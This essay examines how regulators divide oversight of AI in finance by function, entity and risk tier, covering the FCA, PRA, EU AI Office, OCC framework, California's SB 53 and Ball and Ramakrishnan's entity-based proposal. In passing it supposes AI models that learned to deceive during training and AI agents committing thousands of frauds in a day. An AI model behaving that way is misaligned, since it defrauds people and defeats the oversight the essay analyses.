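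According to Addleshaw Goddard, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January by Parliament's Treasury Committee, concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks. The committee thought their wait-and-see approach exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It wanted the FCA to issue practical guidance on consumer protection and managers' accountability by the end of the year, and both authorities to run AI-specific stress tests.

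Breeden rejected the phrase "wait and see". The letter pointed to SS1/23, to regular surveys of AI use that the Bank runs with the FCA, and to the PRA's decision to make AI a supervisory priority for 2026. It said the Bank was running scenario analysis on AI and planned to build on the model risk principles during the year. The letter mostly describes monitoring, discussion and analysis, which help an authority find out what is going wrong. It gives no example of the PRA telling a bank to change an AI model.

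The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published on October 19, 2026, presents good and poor practice from its supervisory work and from firms that test AI under its programs. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three main areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The PRA also supervises banks' governance and resilience, so a bank has to work out for itself whether the FCA's examples are consistent with SS1/23. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the danger of depending too much on suppliers, which the 2023 respondents had also raised.

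The guidance only explains existing rules, but it could make enforcement easier because firms can no longer say they didn't know how those rules applied to AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervisory and enforcement action over failings the FCA found at more than 200 companies.

South Africa adopted Taylor's Twin Peaks model in 2018, although Fin24's *Twin Peaks is not for SA* (2014) had argued against importing it. The country has a Prudential Authority inside the central bank and a separate Financial Sector Conduct Authority. In November 2025 the two authorities published a joint report on AI, based on a survey of about 2,100 financial firms. Roughly half the banks that answered used AI, compared with 8% of non-bank lenders. A joint survey is an easy way to give both authorities the same information. For a credit model, the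 National Credit Regulator also matters, because it oversees consumer credit agreements and is separate from both authorities.

### Does the structure change results?

Several studies have compared countries to see whether the structure of supervision affects how banks perform. In *A Cross-Country Analysis of the Bank Supervisory Framework and Bank Performance*, Barth, Nolle, Phumiwasana and Yago (2003) used data on more than 2,300 banks in 55 countries to test whether profitability depended on the number of supervisory authorities, how much of the financial sector they covered, and how independent those authorities were. The structure of supervision had a weak effect at most.

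Studies of the financial crisis disagree about whether unified supervision helped. Doumpos, Gaganis and Pasiouras (2015) followed more than 1,700 commercial banks from 2000 to 2011 and found that unified supervision reduced the crisis's effect on banks' soundness, mainly for small banks. Masciandaro, Pansini and Quintyn (2013) compared about 100 countries and found that those with more consolidated supervision tended to suffer more economically in 2008 and 2009. Both results can be right, since one concerns banks and the other whole economies, but neither gives a country much reason to reorganize its supervisors.

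In all three studies, it's hard to separate the effect of a supervisory structure from whatever led the country to adopt it, because countries choose their structure, often after a crisis. Few countries had twin peaks during the years studied, and most of the comparisons are between more and less unified supervision, which isn't quite Taylor's question. The studies measure profits, soundness and growth, so they wouldn't count thousands of unfair refusals that a conduct authority prevented. They therefore provide almost no evidence on how well twin peaks protects customers, which is half of its purpose.

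### Same activity, same regulation

The other kind of functional allocation is by activity, and its supporters often sum it up as "same activity, same regulation". The Bank of Canada's *Financial System Review* (2012) argues that conduct rules must apply to a type of business regardless of which institution carries it out, so that competition stays fair. If a phone company and a bank use the same credit model to make the same loans, their customers should get the same protection.

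The main advantage of dividing oversight by function is that the rules can still apply when lending moves outside the banking system. For years many British "buy now, pay later" lenders operated without FCA authorization because short-term, interest-free credit was exempt. Legislation passed in 2025 brought such loans under the FCA from July 2026 when a third party provides them, but a shop that lends directly to its own customers remains exempt. The two loans may look identical to the borrower, so even a reform based on activity can leave a gap that depends on who the lender is.

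British oversight of credit models is similarly uneven. A consumer lender that takes no deposits normally answers to the FCA alone, on both conduct and prudential matters. It must follow the Consumer Duty, as a bank must, but SS1/23 doesn't apply to it, or to banks without approval to use their own models for capital. If the imaginary bank's model were moved to a non-bank lender, the FCA would still supervise conduct, but the PRA would no longer demand independent validation. The reason for the difference is that a failed lender without depositors usually does less damage, but a wrongful refusal harms the applicant just as much at either kind of firm.

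Software suppliers raise the same problem. The Mills Review, an FCA review of AI in retail finance, led the FCA to plan to re-examine its perimeter (the boundary between firms it regulates and firms it doesn't) within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The law firm HSF Kramer says the review also calls for supervision of the whole financial ecosystem, not just single firms. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. However, expectations are weaker than powers, and the FCA generally has to reach a supplier through the firms that buy its products unless the supplier carries out a regulated activity or the Treasury designates it as critical to the financial system.

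Activity-based oversight has more trouble with risks that build up across a firm. Suppose a company with £10 million of capital uses one model to approve loans, price insurance and screen merchants for its payments business. A fault in the model costs it £4 million in each activity. The lending, insurance and payments authorities would each see a loss that the company could absorb, but the combined loss of £12 million would make it insolvent. Borio and colleagues reply that risks of this kind need rules for the whole firm. The PRA can apply such rules to a bank, but if all oversight were divided by activity, no authority would be responsible for adding up the three losses.

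## Dividing oversight by entity

An authority responsible for the whole company in that example would have seen all three losses, and it could have required more than £10 million of capital before any of them occurred. Entity-based allocation is meant for cases like this, where the danger comes from a firm's activities as a whole.

Borio and colleagues distinguish activity-based from entity-based rules by what a regulator needs to know to decide how strict the rule should be. A rule is activity-based if the regulator needs to know about one activity, even where the law applies the rule only to banks. It is entity-based if the regulator needs to know about more than one part of the firm's balance sheet.

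Some rules seem both activity-based and entity-based. Regulators require banks to hold extra capital, called the countercyclical capital buffer, when lending across the economy grows too fast. The trigger is a single activity, but the amount each bank needs depends on its whole balance sheet, so Borio and colleagues classify the buffer as entity-based. Official labels can also be misleading. International regulators described their approach to investment funds as activity-based, yet the main rules constrain the fund as a whole by limiting its total borrowing and requiring it to hold enough assets that it can sell quickly.

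The test also works for rules about AI. A rule that a credit model must predict default equally well for every group of borrowers is activity-based, because it concerns only lending. A limit on how much of a bank's business can depend on one model would be entity-based.

### Why combinations matter

Suppose a firm borrows £100 million overnight and lends it to reliable households for five years. Overnight borrowing is safe for a firm that can repay the next morning, and the household loans are safe for a firm that can wait five years. But a firm that does both will fail if its lenders refuse to renew their loans one morning, even if every household is paying on time.

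*Regulating Entities and Activities*, a 2019 law review article by Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, attributes the near-failure of the insurer AIG in 2008 to the way its derivatives business interacted with its securities lending. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers used several kinds of short-term borrowing to pay for mortgage investments that they couldn't sell quickly. The article also defends entity rules on practical grounds, because regulators can identify an important firm more easily than they can predict which new activity will prove dangerous. Firms can also redesign an activity to escape a rule.

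After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators. The council could designate individual nonbank firms for Federal Reserve supervision, and it designated four. By 2019 all four designations had ended, and the council planned to concentrate on risky activities instead. Kress and colleagues thought this shift was a serious mistake, partly because the council can only recommend activity rules to other agencies, which don't have to adopt them.

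They still want both kinds of rule, because activity rules are better at catching a mistake that many firms make. If 50 lenders buy the same faulty credit model, each lender's supervisor may see only a loss that the lender can afford. An authority that oversees all consumer lending is more likely to notice that the 50 losses have one cause. The United States doesn't have a single regulator with authority across different types of firm, which it would need to do this well.

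### Technology companies that offer finance

Large technology companies make the combination problem harder because many of the services they combine aren't financial. *Regulating fintech* (Restoy, 2021), a speech by the chairman of the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, describes how these companies use data from one service to improve others. Better services attract more users, who produce more data, so a company that started in another business can grow quickly in payments or lending.

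Restoy would choose the type of rule according to its purpose. Rules to protect consumers and prevent money laundering should be activity rules, which apply equally to everyone who provides a service. Rules for financial stability and competition may have to be entity rules, which differ between firms, for instance because only some lenders take deposits. By that reasoning, activity rules should address the credit model's harm to borrowers, and entity rules should address its danger to the lender.

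Restoy wanted more entity rules for technology companies, especially on competition and on keeping services running. A breakdown in a company's computing systems could stop its own payment service and disrupt the banks that rent those systems. Some regulators thought banks should still get most of the attention. MLex's *Big Tech might need bank rules, but not with a heavy hand* reports their argument that Google or Amazon may offer payments but wouldn't face a bank run.

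*Big tech regulation* (Ehrentraud, Lloyd Evans, Restoy and colleagues, 2022) proposes two solutions. Under "segregation", a big tech group would have to put its financial services in a separate part of the group, with limits on sharing data and technology with the rest. Under "inclusion", regulators would create a new category for such groups and apply rules to the whole group, including the parent company. Those rules would deal mostly with governance, conduct and resilience, and less with capital.

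Both proposals address a gap in supervisors' information. A financial supervisor may oversee a group's lending subsidiary but have no legal right to information from the group's other companies. If the parent trains a credit model on people's shopping records and the subsidiary uses it, the supervisor may have the mandate to stop unfair lending and the power to discipline the subsidiary, but no access to the data that would explain the unfairness. Group-wide authority would give the supervisor that access.

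### A proposal to regulate AI developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan apply this reasoning to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems. They argue that regulation should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on computing power instead.

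Much of their argument is about the weaknesses of the main alternative, which is to regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A California bill, SB 1047, would have set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Soon after the governor vetoed it in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by doing more computation after a user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding.

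Training computation is also hard to count. Should the count include failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data? If a covered model helps design a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold, does the law cover the successor? Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but the answers would go out of date and might differ from state to state.

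Some dangers don't come from a model. A spy might steal a secret training method, a saboteur might get a job at the company, or the company might quietly abolish the committee that checks its safety decisions. Other dangers come from two models together. One model might be a skilled autonomous agent without secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a much weaker model has that knowledge. Each could pass a safety test on its own, just as overnight borrowing and five-year loans each look safe separately.

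Rules on uses have a different weakness, which is that a business has little chance of noticing if the model it uses learned to deceive people during training. Such rules can also reach a very large number of people. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

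They compare AI developers to banks and contrast both with drug makers. Once a pill has left the factory, the manufacturer can't usually make it more dangerous. A bank's products can become unsafe overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, and a developer that keeps running and changing its AI is in a similar position. An entity rule also avoids the need to define a "new model". The law could require a developer to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found, whichever model they appear in.

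The proposal specifies who should be covered but not what they should have to do. The requirements could be as light as publishing safety information or as heavy as the licences and constant inspections that governments impose on nuclear plants. It also leaves a lot to other law, such as the law against fraud, which applies whether or not the criminal uses AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't deal with systems that do one job, such as processing insurance claims, so an ordinary credit model would fall outside their regime. However, they allow that impact assessments might be sensible for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

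### Objections to the proposal

A developer might split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They also count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, so a regulator would probably notice such a split.

Small developers are a bigger problem, because a company that spends $50 million might one day build something that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this could happen, and say they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may own powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would rather spend heavily on making essential services harder to attack. They also argue that the largest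 developers would still need their own regime, because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

Their own evidence suggests that the problem could arise quickly. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at mathematics and coding within months. A $1 billion spending trigger would cover OpenAI whatever the size of its models, but smaller companies can use cheaper methods too.

Other harms begin with the business that uses the AI. A bank can mislead thousands of customers by connecting a sound model to an out-of-date list of fees, and a regulator of developers would have no reason to check the list. Overseeing only the use of AI would also be a mistake. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper by Ball, describes a scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each fraud separately,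 and the developer might face no consequences. These problems are a reason to oversee both developer and user, but someone would then have to work out which of them caused a given failure.

A regulator with only five to ten firms to oversee might also adopt their views, since it would get most of its information from them and probably hire many of their former employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't discuss this kind of capture directly, but they acknowledge that the public already depends on large developers to learn how risky their AI is. Published disclosures and independent auditors, which they list among the possible requirements, would let outsiders check the regulator's work. A high spending threshold also makes it harder for large firms to use the rules against small competitors. These measures would help, but the regulator would still need the firms' cooperation to understand the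 technology.

### California's version

California's next bill was more modest. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it followed the veto and the governor's creation of an expert group on frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the equivalent threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times lower. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, so a company couldn't get below the revenue threshold by splitting itself up.

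Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. Large developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The plan must cover matters such as internal governance and protecting models from theft, which concern the whole company rather than any one model.

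SB 53 therefore combines a threshold based on a model with duties that apply to the firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step. The table compares their trigger with California's for four hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Annual revenue | Annual AI research spending | $1 billion spending trigger | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
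| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Covered | All duties |
| Well-funded newcomer | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $2 billion | Covered | Basic duties |
| Technology group with several mid-sized models | 8 × 10^25 | $50 billion | $3 billion | Covered | Not covered |
| Small, efficient developer | 5 × 10^25 | $30 million | $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |

The newcomer has to report incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers, so the attorney general would need another law to penalize it for failing to report. Even a large developer can be fined at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the threshold.

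Neither approach covers small developers. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

SB 53 also falls well short of giving one authority oversight of a whole firm. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general can sue, but the law gives neither the power to inspect a developer or order it to change a model. It deals only with catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A faulty model that led banks to refuse a million good borrowers wouldn't count. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* points out that the law also doesn't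 make developers liable for downstream harm.

### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, separately from the AI systems that companies build with them, such as chatbots. The European Commission, through its AI Office, has sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. A national market surveillance authority usually enforces the rules on systems. A chatbot and the model inside it can therefore have different supervisors, even when one company made both.

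The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to give the AI Office exclusive competence over an AI system when the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its general-purpose model. A provider is the firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. The AI Office's competence also covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The change applied from August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

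The old text already allowed the AI Office to supervise a system if the model came from the same provider, but it didn't exclude national authorities or mention corporate groups. The European Union gave coherence and effectiveness as reasons for the change, along with the wide reach of these systems. It left some systems with national authorities, mainly because specialist supervisors already existed. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows four groups of exceptions:

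- systems related to products under EU product laws, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that law enforcement bodies, border authorities or financial institutions provide, though for financial institutions only high-risk systems directly connected with their financial services;
- systems for the administration of justice.

Most banks build on another company's model, so the AI Office wouldn't supervise their systems even without the exception for financial institutions. The exception matters only if a bank's own group made the model. Suppose a technology group owns both an AI developer and a bank, and the bank builds two tools on the group's model. One assesses loan applications, which makes it high-risk, so a national authority, normally the financial supervisor, supervises it. The other answers questions about opening hours and isn't high-risk, so the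 exception doesn't apply and the AI Office supervises it. The bank would then have two AI Act supervisors for tools built on the same model.

In the cases it oversees, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, and order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep documents. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act, and give reasons if it won't. Because its competence is exclusive, no national authority can enforce the AI Act against that provider in the meantime. This prevents contradictory orders but depends on the AI Office having enough staff, which the amendment's preamble tells the Commission to provide.

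### A bank's customer assistant

A large euro-area bank might use an unrelated developer's general-purpose model to build an assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts and fees. If the bank puts its own name on the assistant, it is then both the provider and the deployer, the AI Act's term for the firm that uses a system.

The AI Office supervises the model. A national market surveillance authority supervises the assistant, because the developer and the bank belong to different groups. That authority may not be the financial supervisor, which normally takes the role only for high-risk systems, and answering questions about fees isn't a high-risk use. The assistant must still meet the Act's transparency obligations, which include making clear to customers that they are talking to a machine. These obligations apply from August 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital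 Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

The bank answers to the European Central Bank (ECB) for its soundness and to national authorities for how it treats customers. The ECB (2026) issued an opinion on the draft amendment on its own initiative, because the draft affected its supervision of banks. Under the AI Act, national authorities that supervise banks' AI should tell the ECB without delay about anything that might matter for that supervision.

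Supervision would change if the bank bought a finished assistant from the developer instead.

| What needs supervision | Bank builds the assistant | Developer supplies its own assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | AI Office | AI Office |
| The assistant's provider | National market surveillance authority (the provider is the bank) | AI Office (the provider is the developer) |
| The bank's use of the assistant | National market surveillance authority | National market surveillance authority |
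| The bank's soundness | ECB | ECB |
| The bank's treatment of customers | National authorities | National authorities |

If the bank pays the developer to make an assistant and launches it under the bank's own name, the bank may count as the provider even though the developer did all the technical work. A national authority might then oversee the assistant instead of the AI Office.

Now suppose the bank-built assistant tells customers that they can go overdrawn for free, when the bank charges €15. If 20,000 customers believe it and each pay the charge once, they lose €300,000 in total. That's trivial for a large bank, so the ECB has little reason to get involved. The national authority responsible for consumer protection has much more reason to, and could make the bank correct the answers and refund the money.

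The consumer authority could deal only with the bank. That would be enough if the bank had given the assistant an old price list, but not if the developer had changed the model and it had begun to misread price lists. The AI Office has power over the developer, but the rules it enforces for models mostly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, systemic risk. It might have no grounds to order the developer to fix mistakes about overdraft fees.

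Getting information from the developer could also be difficult. The AI Act lets a market surveillance authority ask the AI Office for information about a model when its own efforts to get it have failed, and the AI Office must respond within 30 days. However, this applies only to investigations of high-risk systems, and the assistant isn't one. The bank's financial supervisor may be able to get the information another way. Ehrentraud and colleagues note that EU banks' outsourcing contracts should give supervisors the right to inspect the supplier, though that right doesn't by itself let them make the supplier change its product.

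The consumer authority can still protect this bank's customers by having the assistant switched off. If 30 banks in other countries use the same model, their assistants may keep misquoting fees until each bank or its national authority discovers the mistake.

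## Dividing oversight by level of risk

Supervisors don't have the staff to examine every AI system that banks use, so they have to decide which to review first. An assistant that misquotes a €15 overdraft fee would score low on most scales of risk, and most supervisors would probably leave it until they had reviewed the models that decide who gets a loan.

Risk-based supervision turns this choice into a procedure. The supervisor first names its objective, which determines what counts as a risk. It then scores each firm or system on how likely it is to damage that objective and how severe the damage would be. Finally, it sorts the scores into tiers and assigns each tier a level of effort, such as a yearly inspection for the top tier and an occasional questionnaire for the bottom.

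A common way to combine the two scores is to multiply them. On a scale of 1 to 3, a harm that is likely (3) but minor (1) then gets the same result as one that is unlikely (1) but severe (3), although few people would want a supervisor to treat the two harms alike.

Regulators can match their effort to risk in ways other than inspection. The Australian law firm Maddocks gives the example of a licensing authority that grants low-risk applicants an unconditional licence, attaches conditions for medium-risk ones and rejects the rest. Maddocks also distinguishes risk-based supervision from rules that lawmakers design to manage particular risks. Lawmakers assess the risks when they write such rules, and their assessment stays fixed until they amend the law. A supervisor that scores risks as it enforces the rules can change a score without waiting for an amendment. The EU's AI Act mostly relies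 on lawmakers' assessments, while US bank examiners score risks as they supervise, so the examiners can adjust sooner when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

### How closely, or by whom?

A risk tier normally determines only how closely a supervisor watches, not who the supervisor is. In 2025 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) sorted the national banks it supervises into three new groups and raised the thresholds for its toughest examinations. Bloomberg Law's *Some Large Regional Banks Face Lighter Touch in OCC Shake-Up* (2025) reported that some of the largest regional lenders could face easier oversight as a result. The OCC still supervises those lenders.

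But a law can assign a tier to a particular authority. In the euro area, supervision of a bank normally passes from the national supervisor to the European Central Bank when the bank's assets exceed €30 billion. Size is a rough measure of how much damage the bank's failure would do. Similarly, under the AI Act, the technology group's bank in the previous section has different supervisors for its two tools because only one is high-risk.

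Even in these cases, lawmakers had already picked the authorities by entity or by function, and the tier only determines which of them supervises the model. But using tiers this way makes a classification mistake more serious, because the model may end up with an authority that knows little about lending. If the tier determined only the level of effort, a model in the wrong tier would still have the right authority but would get too little attention from it.

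### The OCC's framework

By mid-2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in every routine bank examination, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites a Reuters report. Their questions covered higher-risk uses such as lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. The examiners were mostly gathering facts and didn't require any particular practices.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these conversations, *Super Intelligence* (2026). It is aimed mainly at generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The US government has called AI "Super Intelligence" since an executive order published in October 2026, and the term includes the ordinary systems that banks already use. A conventional credit model like the imaginary bank's falls mainly under separate guidance from April 2026, which the OCC and two other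 agencies also describe as risk-based. The November framework would matter more if the bank used an AI agent to read and decide loan applications.

The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
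| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | Human review (in or on the loop); cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Human review (in or on the loop); governance and accountability; reporting and transparency; performance monitoring |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
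| Assurance | What evidence there is that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

A human in the loop approves each output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop watches the system run by itself and can step in.

The tiers depend more on the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank gives the system, and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a lending agent would belong in a lower tier if it wrote recommendations for a loan officer than if it sent out refusals itself. Systems in higher tiers may need tighter limits on their autonomy, more independent validation and stronger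 backup arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, and the impact on customers and finances.

The framework has one examiner review model risk, privacy, compliance and resilience, which makes it easier to connect test results with harm to borrowers. An examiner who reads the agent's validation report alongside the bank's compliance file may notice that the group with the worst predictions also complains most. But the framework doesn't enlarge the OCC's mandate. If the examiner finds a harm that no law within the OCC's responsibility covers, the most useful response is to report it to someone outside the OCC.

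The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, reasoning that it adds to or changes risks banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. This means that people who understand lending oversee a faulty lending agent. But the losses from one model may show up under several headings, and the OCC says it does not require banks to add them up. The company in the earlier example had the same problem when a single fault lost it £4 million in each of three businesses. An examiner can use the framework to trace how a fault spreads between categories, but must do so on their own initiative.

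None of this binds the banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and that examiners reviewing a small community bank should scale their work to its size and complexity. Morrison Foerster thinks banks can still use the framework to learn what examiners are likely to ask.

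Examiners may also have less room to act on the answers. In August, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation completed standards that direct examiners to material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies wanted less attention to process and documentation. But documentation is one of the sixteen components. If a bank kept poor records of its agent's refusals, an examiner might have little basis for a formal criticism unless the gap threatened the bank's finances or broke a law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to drop the new limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

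### The states' playbook

State regulators published their own guide seven weeks before the OCC did. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that the states' umbrella group issued questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The guide covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

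The two documents use similar methods but apply to different firms. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though most are small and the OCC's national banks hold more of the industry's assets. State agencies also license many non-bank lenders, and *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the states as defining AI oversight for financial technology companies as well. A state examiner with the playbook could therefore ask banks and non-bank lenders the same questions, which the PRA can't do in Britain.

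The playbook is optional, so its effect depends on whether and how each state uses it. State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. A state examiner and a federal examiner could therefore put the same model in different tiers.

### The logic of the AI Act's tiers

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Lawmakers sorted uses of AI into tiers in advance rather than having a supervisor score each system, and a system's intended purpose normally determines its tier. Slides from NCCOB, North Carolina's banking regulator, list the four tiers as unacceptable risk (such as social scoring), high risk (such as critical infrastructure), limited risk and minimal risk. The Act bans the first and attaches strict duties to the second. Limited-risk systems mainly face transparency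 rules, and minimal-risk systems face almost no specific requirements.

The harms that count are harms to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Assessing an individual's creditworthiness is a high-risk use because a refusal can shut someone out of housing or other essentials. A bank's losses don't count. Suppose a bank uses AI to forecast how fast depositors would withdraw their money in a panic. If the forecast is far too low, the bank may keep too little cash and fail. But the model makes no decision about any individual, so it would normally fall into the minimal tier. A model that assesses loans to property companies would probably land there too, because the high-risk category covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies. (The Act's preamble also exempts models that calculate capital requirements.)

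The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, so a danger to solvency isn't enough. I don't think that makes the tiers wrong, because prudential supervisors already look after solvency and the AI Act leaves their powers intact. But a bank's managers could see "minimal risk" in the compliance file and conclude that the withdrawal model needs little testing.

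Human review also does less to lower a tool's risk level under EU rules than under the OCC's framework. A tool that profiles individual applicants to score their credit is high-risk in the EU even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

### Scoring the credit model twice

The choice of objective can change a model's tier even when supervisors agree on all the facts. For example, the imaginary bank's credit model underestimates defaults in group B. If likelihood and severity are each scored from 1 to 3, this fault scores 3 for likelihood because it already exists.

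For harm to capital, severity is 1 if losses exceed the model's forecast by less than 10% of the bank's capital, 2 if by 10% to 50%, and 3 if by more than 50%. For harm to applicants, severity is 1 if the bank refuses fewer than 100 reliable borrowers, 2 if it refuses 100 to 1,000, and 3 if it refuses more than 1,000. The score is likelihood multiplied by severity. Scores up to 3 are in the low tier, 4 is in the medium tier, and 6 and 9 are in the high tier.

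The fault costs $567,000 more than forecast. That is 0.14% of a large bank's $400 million in capital, but 11% of a small bank's $5 million. At either bank, the model rejects at least the 126 reliable people whom better data would have identified.

| Model | Score for harm to capital | Tier | Score for harm to applicants | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit model, large bank | 3 × 1 = 3 | Low | 3 × 2 = 6 | High |
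| Credit model, small bank | 3 × 2 = 6 | High | 3 × 2 = 6 | High |
| Credit model with stricter cut-off, small bank | 3 × 1 = 3 | Low | 3 × 3 = 9 | High |
| Withdrawal forecast, either bank | 2 × 3 = 6 | High | 2 × 1 = 2 | Low |

At the large bank, a prudential supervisor would have good reason to leave the credit model alone, while a conduct supervisor would want to look at it soon. If the small bank used the model instead, only the score for capital would change, because the applicants would be the same people.

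In the third row, the small bank uses the stricter cut-off, makes 4,920 loans and has 318 defaults, 72 more than the model predicts. The excess loss is $324,000, or 6.5% of capital, so the model drops into the prudential supervisor's low tier. But the bank now refuses another 1,124 people who would have repaid, so the prudential supervisor would reduce its scrutiny just as the harm to applicants grew. The model would have stayed in the high tier if the boundary for severity had been 5% of capital instead of 10%.

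The withdrawal forecast is the opposite case. The bank does not use it to refuse customers. I gave it a likelihood of 2 because panics are uncommon, and a severity of 3 because the bank might fail.

### Black and Baldwin's criticisms

The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010), criticized scoring systems for reflecting the objectives of the regulator that designs them. Regulators with different objectives may therefore give the same case very different priority, which makes it hard for them to share the work.

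One option is to score a model for each objective and combine the scores. Averaging them would give the withdrawal forecast a 4 and put it in the medium tier, although it could destroy the bank. Using the higher score is safer, but it would put all four rows of the table in the high tier and save no effort. The OCC includes both customer and financial impact among its factors and leaves the weighting to judgment. That's reasonable for an experienced examiner, but two examiners could reach different answers. The remaining option is to keep the scores separate and have the people responsible for each objective use the score for that objective. I think this is the best option, but it amounts to functional allocation with tiers inside each half.

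Black and Baldwin also warned that regulators may neglect low-scoring risks, which can be serious in large numbers. If the assistants at all 30 banks in the earlier example made the same mistake about overdrafts, and it lost each bank's customers €300,000, the total loss would be €9 million, but each supervisor would still see a minor problem.

A low score can also be wrong. In 2006 the UK regulator judged Northern Rock unlikely to fail, allowed up to three years before the next full assessment and set no program of corrective work, according to its own review. The run on the bank came in September 2007. Low scores are hard to correct because the supervisor stops collecting the information that would reveal the mistake. It keeps its mandate and powers over a low-tier model, but if nobody asks for the test results, the failure mode can end up with no one overseeing it.

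Defenders of risk-based supervision can fairly answer that any supervisor with limited staff neglects something, and that a written score at least lets outsiders challenge its choice of what to neglect. Supervisors can also check the bottom tier without using many staff. The Hampton Review, a 2005 report on inspections for the British government, recommended that risk-based systems always include a small amount of random inspection. Another option is a thematic review, which examines one issue across many firms.

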